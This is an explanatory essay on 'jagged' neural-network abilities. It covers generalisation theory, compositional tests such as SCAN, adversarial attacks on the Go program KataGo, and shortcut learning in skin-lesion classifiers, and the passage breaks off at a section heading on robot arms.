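# Why neural networks master trained tasks and fail at neighbouring ones

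## What does it mean to do a task well without the general ability behind it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. The bottom layer receives a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a dog photograph. Each layer transforms the list and passes it on, until the top layer gives an answer, such as the dog's breed. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, a separate program measures the error in the network's answers and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

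Networks built this way recognise images, translate between languages, beat the best human players at Go and write software. They also fail at problems that look to a person much like the ones they have just solved. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked how a system that outdoes people at advanced mathematics can fail at elementary-school problems, and why it may answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with an equivalent one. The puzzle is about adjacent problems, meaning problems that anyone with the ability to solve the original ought to solve as well.

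Much of the current argument is about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to make the word that actually came next more likely. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights, and later models are probably larger. Further training, much of it on human ratings of answers, turns a language model into a chatbot. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out long working before it answers. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. For example, GSM8K contains over eight thousand school maths word problems.

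### What a test score guarantees

Researchers usually test a network by dividing the available examples at random, training it on one part and testing it on the other. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) note in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades, researchers on language processing required only that the test items differ from the training items. Both sets came from the same source and had the same make-up.

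Write P for the training distribution, meaning the range of examples from which the training data come, with their frequencies. Let f be the trained network, x an input and y the right answer, and let the loss be 0 when f(x) is right and 1 when it is wrong. The network's expected error is then

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)],

the average loss over examples drawn from P. A held-out test estimates this number, and estimates it well. By a standard inequality of probability theory, a test of 10,000 independently drawn items gives, with 95% confidence, an error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true R_P.

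If a different distribution Q contains the same inputs as P in other proportions, R_Q is at most R_P multiplied by the largest factor by which any input has become more common. A network with an error rate of 1% can therefore reach 50% if the inputs it gets wrong become fifty times as frequent. If Q contains inputs that never occur under P, there is no such bound, and a network with a perfect score on P can fail completely on Q. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training distribution.

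A table that lists the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries and scores 100% on those pairs. It scores 0% on sums of three-digit numbers, because it has no entry for sums like 347 + 285. The procedure that children learn at school handles both. To add 347 and 285, a child adds the units (7 + 5 = 12), writes 2 and carries 1, then adds the tens with the carry (4 + 8 + 1 = 13), writes 3 and carries 1, and finally adds the hundreds with the carry (3 + 2 + 1 = 6) to get 632. The same steps work for any number of columns. The table and the procedure give the same answers on the original 10,000 pairs, so no test made from those pairs can distinguish them.

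Testing a program on held-out pairs can expose memorisation, but passing doesn't prove that the program can add larger numbers. A table that stores 8,000 of the pairs fails on the 2,000 that the tester held back. A program built to handle exactly two columns, which carries correctly from units to tens, passes on all 2,000. It has generalised to new pairs, but it still cannot add 347 and 285. The score also depends on which pairs the tester chooses. A program that never carries is right whenever the two units digits add up to 9 or less, which is true of 55 of their 100 combinations. It scores 55% on evenly drawn pairs and 100% on a test that happens to contain only sums without a carry.

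A shortcut is a rule that works on the training and test examples but is not the one the designers wanted to teach. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives a 2018 example of a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had more often laid rulers beside malignant lesions.

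With language models, outsiders also rarely know what P is, because the training text is vast and usually secret. Hupkes and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to judge whether an impressive answer reflects generalisation or recall. If the training data contains test items or near copies of them, which is called data contamination, a held-out test becomes a test of the table again. Mitchell cites a programming benchmark where GPT-4 did very well on problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

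### Three things that "generalisation" can mean

Systematic generalisation means correctly applying a learned rule, or correctly recombining learned parts, in cases absent from training. For example, someone who has practised only two-digit sums can be tested on three-digit ones. Hupkes and colleagues call the recombining kind compositional generalisation, and define it as mapping new inputs made of familiar elements to their correct outputs.

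Transfer means applying what was learned on one task to a different task or setting. A child who learns multiplication faster because they can already add shows transfer. Rohlfs's survey *Generalization in neural networks* (2022) includes under transfer a network's move to new kinds of pictures (from photographs to cartoons, say), to new sets of possible answers, and to another medium such as text.

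Robustness to noise is steadiness under small disturbances that leave the problem as it was, such as a smudged digit or a stray space. Rohlfs files it under stability, well below abstraction in level of generality. (Hupkes and colleagues use "robustness" more broadly, for solutions that do not lean on accidental patterns in the training data.)

Any of the three can easily occur without the others. An addition table with a good scanner can handle smudged digits but cannot add three-digit numbers. A program that carries correctly over any number of columns may crash on a stray space. A failure of one sort is therefore poor evidence about the others, and it matters which sort an experiment has found.

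### Performance and competence

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky addressed a version of this problem in linguistics. He separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Natural speech is full of false starts, slips and changes of plan, so a linguist has to use imperfect data to infer which rules a speaker has mastered. Chomsky also rejected the view, which he attributed to Ferdinand de Saussure, that a language is an inventory of items. He described it instead as a system of processes that can generate indefinitely many sentences. The addition table is an inventory in this sense, and the carrying procedure is a small generative system.

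A machine's performance is what it does when observed, such as its score on a test, and its competence is the general ability the test is supposed to measure. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that researchers had neglected this distinction when comparing people with neural networks, and that either can exceed the other. The familiar case is good performance with little general ability behind it, but a creature can also have an ability that some unrelated obstacle hides.

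His examples of hidden competence come from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, apparently surprised. Their poor hand control had concealed what they knew. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because signing does not require a human vocal tract, his failure makes a real lack of competence more likely.

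Firestone attributed some machine failures partly to superficial constraints and others to deeper differences from people. Some image-recognition networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". These networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone gave people such images and a similarly restricted choice, people agreed with the network more often than chance. The effect was modest, so it shows that the answer format explains some of the strange labelling, but not that it explains all of it. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple visual relations. The networks learned to judge whether two shapes touch or whether one encloses the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same. That task has only two possible answers and people find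 it trivial, and Firestone could identify no superficial constraint that would explain the failure. He concluded that this difference was deep, at least for the networks of that period.

The distinction could excuse any failure unless someone names the obstacle, removes it and checks whether the failure goes away. A person who cannot add two forty-digit numbers in their head can do it with pencil and paper, but paper would not help the two-column program. Hupkes and colleagues describe how researchers often take a failure to generalise as proof that a model never learned the intended task. That inference is sometimes right, but the failure can also come from some other obstacle in the test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* bases advice on testing on Firestone's distinction, and also draws on Hu and Frank's finding that a task's incidental demands can mask a language model's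 abilities.

### Mitchell's claim and how it developed

In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, Mitchell (2019) took the fragility of the best networks of the day as a sign that they lacked humanlike understanding, and thought deeper networks and larger datasets alone were unlikely to provide it. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, states that even the most successful networks can fail unexpectedly on inputs that differ slightly from their training data. The theory behind much of machine learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, but people regularly apply what they know in situations unlike the ones in which they learned it.

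The workshop report also distinguishes a benchmark from the task it represents. Networks approached human accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but remained far below the human level at recognising objects in general. The Winograd Schema questions are a stronger example because they were written to be impossible to answer by "cheap tricks", yet they contained subtle statistical patterns that let models do well anyway.

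*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes mistakes people make when they interpret AI results. One is the "first-step fallacy", a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which people count success in a narrow area as progress along a continuum that ends in general intelligence. Another is naming a benchmark after the skill its designers hope it measures. After machines beat the human scores on the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that computers read better than people. According to Mitchell, such benchmarks covered very limited versions of the abilities they are named after, and many could be passed with shortcuts.

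The networks of 2020 mostly did one task each. A current language model has been trained on an enormous range of text and can attempt nearly any question, so it is no longer clear which cases count as "unlike the training data". Mitchell's 2026 version of the point is therefore about prediction. She writes in The Yale Review that "for humans, one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but that in AI it does not. She adds that the odd failures have persisted as the systems improved. The people she cites include the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who argued in late 2025 that the models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

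"Predict" can mean two things here, and the evidence for them differs. Across systems, it means that the model that does best on one test also does best on a similar one, which is often true. Recht and colleagues assembled 10,000 new pictures by the same conventions as ImageNet, and Rohlfs compared twelve well-known networks on the original test pictures and the new ones. Every network lost between 11.8 and 13.6 percentage points. The drop may have come from years of tuning against the old pictures or from some unnoticed difference in the new ones. The order of the networks hardly changed, so the old scores were a good guide to which network was better, though they overstated how good each one was.

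Mitchell's claim is about how likely a single system is to solve a problem when it has already solved an adjacent one. Two average scores are not enough to determine this. Suppose a model gets 80% on a set of questions and 80% on a set of slightly altered versions. It may have failed on the same fifth both times, and so solved the altered version of every question it had answered correctly. But if it failed on entirely different questions, it got the altered version wrong for a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the results question by question.

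### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) brought the word "jagged" into the discussion with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of office work. They proposed that some tasks are well within AI's abilities while others that seem similarly difficult are outside them. They tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some working with GPT-4 and some without. According to the journal version, on 18 tasks chosen to be within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On a business problem chosen to be outside those abilities, 84% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts.

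These figures measure people working with a model, and part of the loss came from consultants who relied on it too much. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves. In *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces "jagged intelligence" to Karpathy's message of 25 July 2024 about language models that solve complex mathematical problems but fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultancy study, replied with a link to the paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before.

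Both uses measure models against what people find difficult. A profile looks jagged when one orders tasks by human difficulty, but it might look smoother in another order, for instance by how often similar problems occur in the training data. The unevenness is still real, and anyone deciding what to entrust to a model will rely on the human order, at least until somebody finds a better one.

### What the dispute is about

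The dispute is over whether a system that has solved one problem can be trusted with neighbouring ones, and if not, why not. The claim does not imply that neural networks are weak or that they only look things up. By late 2026 language models had proved famous open theorems, and they could not have looked up proofs that nobody had yet written. Mitchell's own essay credits AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with help on long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. The claim also does not imply that any particular failure will last, since developers can train a model on the exact question it got wrong.

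There are five proposed explanations, and more than one may be right. Training may produce many narrow rules, each of which works for its own set of cases, where a person would learn one general rule. Models may do badly at things people seldom write down, because the training text contains little about them. Developers may have improved models most where they have checkable rewards, which are training signals from an automatic check of the answer, such as a passing software test or a verified proof. Networks may lack things that human minds have, which Mitchell says include a body and active engagement with the world. Finally, much of the gap may come from faulty tests, in which a badly worded question or an unequal comparison with people makes a model seem to lack an ability.

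## Can networks recombine familiar parts in new ways?

In 1988, long before language models existed, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn predicted that neural networks would have trouble with adjacent problems. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, was about connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a network of simple connected units. They started from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and held that a theory of the mind has to explain it.

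### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can learn the line for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this, and the traditional explanation is that they know how sentences divide into parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and "loves" goes between two noun phrases, then a speaker who knows the pattern can form both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to thought, arguing that the mental representations behind these two thoughts must consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

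They believed that networks had no way to represent such arrangements. A connection between two units means only that one unit's activity affects the other's, so it cannot represent one as a part of the other or as its grammatical subject. Some connectionists had proposed separate units for roles, such as "John as the one who acts" and "Mary as the one acted upon". But then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Adding a unit for "the one who loves Mary" distinguishes the two, but this approach would require nearly as many units as the language has sentences.

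Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could imitate a symbol-processing computer. In that case, they said, the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would only implement them. A network that behaves systematically therefore doesn't answer their challenge unless something about networks explains why it must behave that way. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of only four sentences. A creature could store the four as a list and use them all perfectly, but the list would not explain why every such creature can use all four and none can use only three.

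Symbols may not explain recombination either. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that representations can have parts that aren't free to change places. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that someone could write a symbolic grammar in which "John" may only come first, but they reply that it would need an extra rule, so symbolic systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default.

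Experiments can test only whether a network behaves systematically, which is also what matters to anyone who wants to rely on it for neighbouring problems.

### SCAN

The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni built a test for this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs each of 20,910 commands in simplified English with the sequence of actions that carries it out. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN means a left turn. A few rules cover all the commands. For example, the sequence for "x twice" is the sequence for x written two times.

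Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of the recurrent network, a design that reads a command one word at a time and was then the standard for translation. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best variant got 99.8% of the rest right. When they trained on only 4%, accuracy was still about 93%.

Accuracy fell sharply when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. In one experiment, the training commands required up to 22 actions and the test commands required 24 to 48. The best network variant scored 20.8%, and the variant that Lake and Baroni judged best overall scored 13.8%. Some of the errors came from stopping too soon. When the researchers forced the network to produce the right number of actions, the best variant's score rose to 60.2%.

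In another experiment, the networks were trained on "jump" only as a one-word command, but on every combination using "walk", "run" or "look". They were then tested on combinations such as "jump twice". The variant that did best on this test got 1.2% right, and the variant that did best across all the experiments got 0.08%. When the new command was "turn left" instead, the networks got about 90% right. The left-turn action appears in many other training answers, such as the answer to "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump".

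Even when it scored 90%, the network was not following the rule a person would use. In one typical run, it correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that used "and" or "after" to join "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase, although it carried out both correctly on their own.

Lake and Baroni conceded that a network might have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of these commands, accuracy on the other combinations was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The network could generalise, but only gradually and from many examples, whereas a learner that knew the rule would have needed none.

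These results are dated, and they came from small networks trained only on SCAN. Convolutional networks, better known for image recognition, later did better on the test, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors still followed no rule. The test is also poorly suited to current language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, point out that it depends on controlling what a network was trained on, and that pretraining text probably already covers English as simple as SCAN's.

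### Training on a stream of small grammars

Lake and Baroni later reported, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), that a standard network could pass the new-verb test after a different kind of training. They used a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about 1.4 million weights.

In each round of training, a program generates a small grammar. Four nonsense words name colours, and three more stand for operations, such as repeating a colour three times. The program then produces up to 14 worked examples in this grammar and some new instructions. The network receives the examples and one new instruction as a single string of symbols, and must produce the correct row of coloured circles.

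The next round uses another grammar, in which "dax" may mean green instead of red, or may be an operation, so remembering its earlier meaning doesn't help. Over 100,000 such rounds, the way to reduce the error is to work out the meanings from the examples and combine them. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network has to handle a new grammar using only the examples in its input.

Lake and Baroni reserved one grammar for the comparison with people. In this grammar, "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so if "wif" is green and "dax" is red, "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so if "lug" is blue, "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people recruited online studied 14 examples and then answered 10 new instructions. They were correct 80.7% of the time.

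The network gave the systematic answer 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled from its possible answers. It scored 100% when they took the best answers from the most systematic training run. For answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's scores are close to people's partly because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people had made them.

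A version of the method also reduced the error on SCAN's new-verb test to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. But the method failed every time on the longer commands.

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because a standard network could match human systematicity once its training rewarded recombination. They also said that their method works when a new grammar resembles the training grammars, but does not by itself prepare a network for grammars of a different kind.

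### The 2026 reply

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the 2023 network that its makers had trained without the human-like mistakes and described as perfectly systematic. They first kept the reserved grammar and its examples and changed only the final instruction. Of 100 randomly generated instructions, the network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

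The network often failed on an instruction that differed by one word from one it had handled. In each grammar, one colour word appears in the examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. Call its colour blue, and call another colour red. The instruction "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give three blues followed by red, blue, red. The network produced this in 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46%. Counting a second possible reading of the instruction raises the figure to 70%, and shuffling the examples raises it to 86%. The network had handled "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but the correct answer there is six blue discs, so a mistake in the order would not show.

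Accuracy on the red-and-blue instruction also depended on which colour was new. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, although the colours have the same role in the grammar.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed "repeat three times" in the grammar to other numbers of repetitions. The training grammars had contained only operations whose results were 2 to 8 circles long. The network could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving it as it is. It failed even when the instruction was one of the worked examples and it only had to copy the answer. When the researchers retrained it without operations that gave four circles, it could not reliably repeat something four times, even though its training had included three and five.

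The failures at one and nine repetitions extend the limit that Lake and Baroni had already stated. The failures within the reserved grammar are stronger evidence against a general method, because they involve the kind of combinations the network had practised. Its score of 100% on ten instructions overstated how general its method was. The missing case of four is also hard to reconcile with a general rule for repetition.

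The reply also has a gap, because nobody tested people on the new instructions, and people had got about a fifth of the original ones wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail as the network did. That is easy to believe for the missing four, but it is still a guess. The 2023 study shows that ordinary parts and the right practice can produce a great deal of recombination, including on the SCAN test that earlier networks had failed. It doesn't show that the network learned to recombine in general. Fodor and Pylyshyn had also asked for an explanation of why a network must be systematic, and the study doesn't give one.

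### When ordinary networks do recombine

A network may not need special training if it sees enough combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with the simplest kind of layered network. They built each task from several modules, which are tables of numbers. A weighted sum of these tables defines a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The network receives a description of the task and an input list, and has to predict the output list. The researchers trained it on some combinations of modules and tested it on others.

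With 16 modules in combinations of up to three, the predictions accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on unseen combinations. This held whether the description was a list of modules, a sentence or a few worked examples. Larger networks did better, even though they also have more room to memorise. Memorising soon becomes impractical, since choosing 6 modules out of 32 already gives 906,192 combinations. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but they did not prove that training will find such a solution.

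They also found which training sets make recombination possible:

- Every module has to appear in training.
- No group of modules may appear only with one another. If one does, several different families of tasks fit the training data equally well, and no learner of any kind could tell which is right.
- No module may be very rare. It does no harm if a few are especially common.

The training set for SCAN's new-verb test lacks this kind of evidence, because it never shows "jump" combined with anything. People presumably manage without it by treating "jump" as a verb like "walk". Part of the networks' failure therefore came from the training set, which is consistent with accuracy rising to 88.4% once the set contained 32 combinations with "jump".

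A much larger language model shows a similar dependence on combined examples. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion weights, had 64 attempts at each problem that combined two operations. It solved none of the problems when its further training included no combined examples, and 33.6% when it included 250. The gains were uneven, with the model solving 60% to 69% of the problems for some outer operations and none for "crop". *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that a greater variety of combinations in training improves recombination in image networks, but more data without more variety does not.

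Redhardt and colleagues could also tell from the activity of a network's units whether it had succeeded. In networks that recombined well, a simple linear formula could recover the current task's modules from this activity. But a network can fail to use information it holds internally. Dhar and colleagues tested older open language models on inferences such as "a red car is a red vehicle" and "a small elephant is not a small animal". In every model family, the internal activity carried information about the right answers, but the models' actual answers were often poor and did not reliably improve with size.

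Networks may sometimes appear to recombine familiar parts without doing so. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply several functions in sequence to a string of letters, then tested them on new sequences. For example, the functions "sort the letters" and "give the most frequent letter" turn "banana" into "a" in either order. A network that has practised one order can therefore answer the other without recombining anything.

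Pruthi and colleagues removed such overlaps by making each function a random table that replaces every letter with another. Networks trained to give only the final answer then scored 0% on new sequences, even sequences of just two functions. Networks trained to write out the result of each step stayed almost perfect. In a second set of functions, which included sorting, the final-answer networks scored 4% when no test sequence overlapped with a training sequence and 70% when all of them did. The 4% depends on a strict definition of novelty, which counts two sequences as overlapping if they agree on as few as 1% of inputs. When the researchers raised that threshold to 95%, the networks scored 84% on the sequences that counted as new.

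Networks became steadily less accurate, even when they wrote out the steps, as the functions' usual positions in the sequence differed more between training and test. The step-by-step networks also did worse on sequences much longer or shorter than those they were trained on.

Redhardt and colleagues' networks also gave only final answers, and their results likely differ from this 0% because the parts combine differently. Their modules add together, so a network can process them in parallel. In a sequence, the second function needs the result of the first, and a network that writes out no intermediate steps has to compute both in one pass.

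Ordinary networks recombine familiar parts when training shows every part often enough, in varied combinations, and in the positions where it will appear in the test. When the parts form a chain, the network must also output the intermediate results, unless the new chain is equivalent to a function it has already learned. A person who understands a rule seems to need much less than this to apply it to new combinations.

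### What tests of this kind leave out

*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) describes three simplifications in the usual tests. First, the tests state what to do, as a SCAN command does, whereas most practical problems give only the goal and leave the solver to find the steps. Second, the parts hardly affect one another; for example, "twice" does the same thing to "jump" as to "walk". Third, the tests rely on longer sequences as the main sign of difficulty.

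In their alternative, TranSGrid, a network sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move shifts or swaps a row or column, or rotates a block of four cells. Later moves can undo or hide the effects of earlier ones. Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million randomly generated problems. The largest solved 79.6% of new random problems, but only 55.3% of problems the researchers had built to include interacting moves, and 15.8% of the hardest third of these. Among the problems with interacting moves, it solved only 54.3% of those needing five to eight moves, well within the range it had practised, so length does not fully explain the failures.

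Qi and colleagues then restored the simplifications. When the moves acted on separate parts of the board, the largest network's score rose to 78.4%, about its level on random problems. When the researchers supplied every move except the last, the score rose to 65.3% with one answer per problem and 78.4% with eight. They conclude that either simplification makes the task an ordinary held-out test again. The evidence is stronger for separating the moves, because supplying the earlier moves closed the gap only when the network could give eight answers.

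These were small networks with no other training, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. Gaps in the training data may also explain part of the result, since random sequences of moves seldom contain the particular combinations that cancel out. But the experiment identifies a weakness in the favourable results, because a network that passes a recombination test when the parts act independently can still fail when the same parts interfere with one another.

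## Does skill at a game or an image task survive small changes?

The recombination tests use artificial commands, grammars and grids. Networks trained on games, medical photographs and robot control fail in similar ways, sometimes after a change a person would hardly notice.

### Breakout

In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the standard game with A3C, one of the best game-playing methods of the time. An A3C network receives the screen and chooses an action, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to points. After 200,000 frames, the researchers stopped training and changed the layout but not the physics.

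When the researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels, the network averaged 0.6 points per game. It averaged 9.6 with a wall in the middle of the screen, and 6.8 when the bricks reappeared in a random place after each hit. The researchers' own program, the Schema Network, scored 41.4, 35.2 and 21.4 on these versions, respectively, and 36.3 on the standard game. It learns rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and uses them to plan its moves. These rules still hold when the paddle is raised, so the program can use them to make a new plan.

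Kansky and colleagues gave no A3C score for the standard game, so this experiment doesn't show that A3C had mastered Breakout before the change. A3C's scores also varied widely (the average of 0.6 has a standard deviation of 20), and the Schema Network received a ready-made list of objects instead of raw pixels. Giving A3C similar information raised its average with the shifted paddle only to 11.1.

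Another of their tests partly addresses the doubt about mastery. They trained both programs until their scores levelled off on a version with randomly mixed brick colours, where hitting a brick in two of the eight colours lost a point. Then they put all the penalty bricks on one side. The Schema Network aimed for the other side and averaged 5.8. A3C showed no preference, and averaged −3.8 from pixels alone and 1.6 with the object information.

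### Go

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. Its strength depends partly on the number of "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

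Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where each move takes over an hour.

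The attacker places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring and captures it. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can copy it.

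All these positions are legal in the game KataGo was trained on. KataGo's low average error did not protect it once an opponent could choose which positions came up.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, beginning in December 2022. The original attacker soon won 0 of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that version, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

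Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again and tried two others:

- **More practice with rings.** KataGo's developer kept adding examples, including some from the newer attacks. Another attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, with a larger, oblong ring.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker, which needed less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
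- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. The researchers trained a transformer instead, and an attacker with a ring beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

Another attack, unrelated to rings, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating positions then kept it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

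After the repairs, attacks took more computation to find, and Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. But KataGo had to learn the rings in different attacks more or less one by one, while people find them much alike and about equally easy to defend against. With the convolutional design ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

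The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, since no human player faces an opponent that has practised against a frozen copy of them. Such practice may explain why the attackers found the weakness, but it doesn't explain why KataGo kept missing a danger that a novice can learn to spot.

### Rulers in photographs of skin

An image network can fail even when no opponent is searching for its weaknesses. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use.

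The skin-lesion network in Mitchell's Yale Review example had learned such a rule, relying partly on rulers. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO* that rulers were an informative cue because doctors mostly measure the lesions that worry them.

Suppose that 90% of the photographs of malignant lesions and 10% of those of benign lesions show a ruler. On 100 photographs of each kind, the rule "ruler means malignant" gets 90 of each right, an accuracy of 90%. It would score about the same on held-out photographs from the same collection. On 100 photographs of each kind from a clinic that uses no rulers, the rule labels every lesion benign, so it misses all 100 cancers and its accuracy falls to 50%. If only 5% of the clinic's lesions are malignant, the rule still misses every cancer but scores 95%, and anyone who checks only the overall accuracy will think it has improved.

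Suppose another network judges the lesion itself and is right 80% of the time in any clinic. It is far more useful, but it scores ten points lower on the original photographs. Training that only counts errors on those photographs will therefore favour the ruler. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) argues that removing such cues usually lowers a network's measured accuracy, because the network loses an advantage it would not have had in practice.

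To measure the effect of rulers, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) superimposed scale bars on skin photographs and gave the images to a commercially approved network for detecting melanoma. The network still detected 87% to 95.7% of the melanomas, but with four of the scale bars, it correctly identified only 0% to 43.9% of the benign lesions. The lesions were the same, so the bars must have caused the extra false alarms.

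Other background cues can be just as informative. Attia and Mukherjee cite an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a network trained on photographs with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. Attia and Mukherjee's own method, CAMEO, estimates which pixels belong to the lesion, repaints the skin around it in varied tones, and retrains the network on the new images. This cut background-driven errors nearly fourfold without reducing accuracy. Most of the benefit came from breaking the link between background and diagnosis, and the choice of skin tones mattered little. The method can therefore handle background cues that nobody has identified, but it doesn't remove misleading cues inside the lesion's outline.

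### Robot arms

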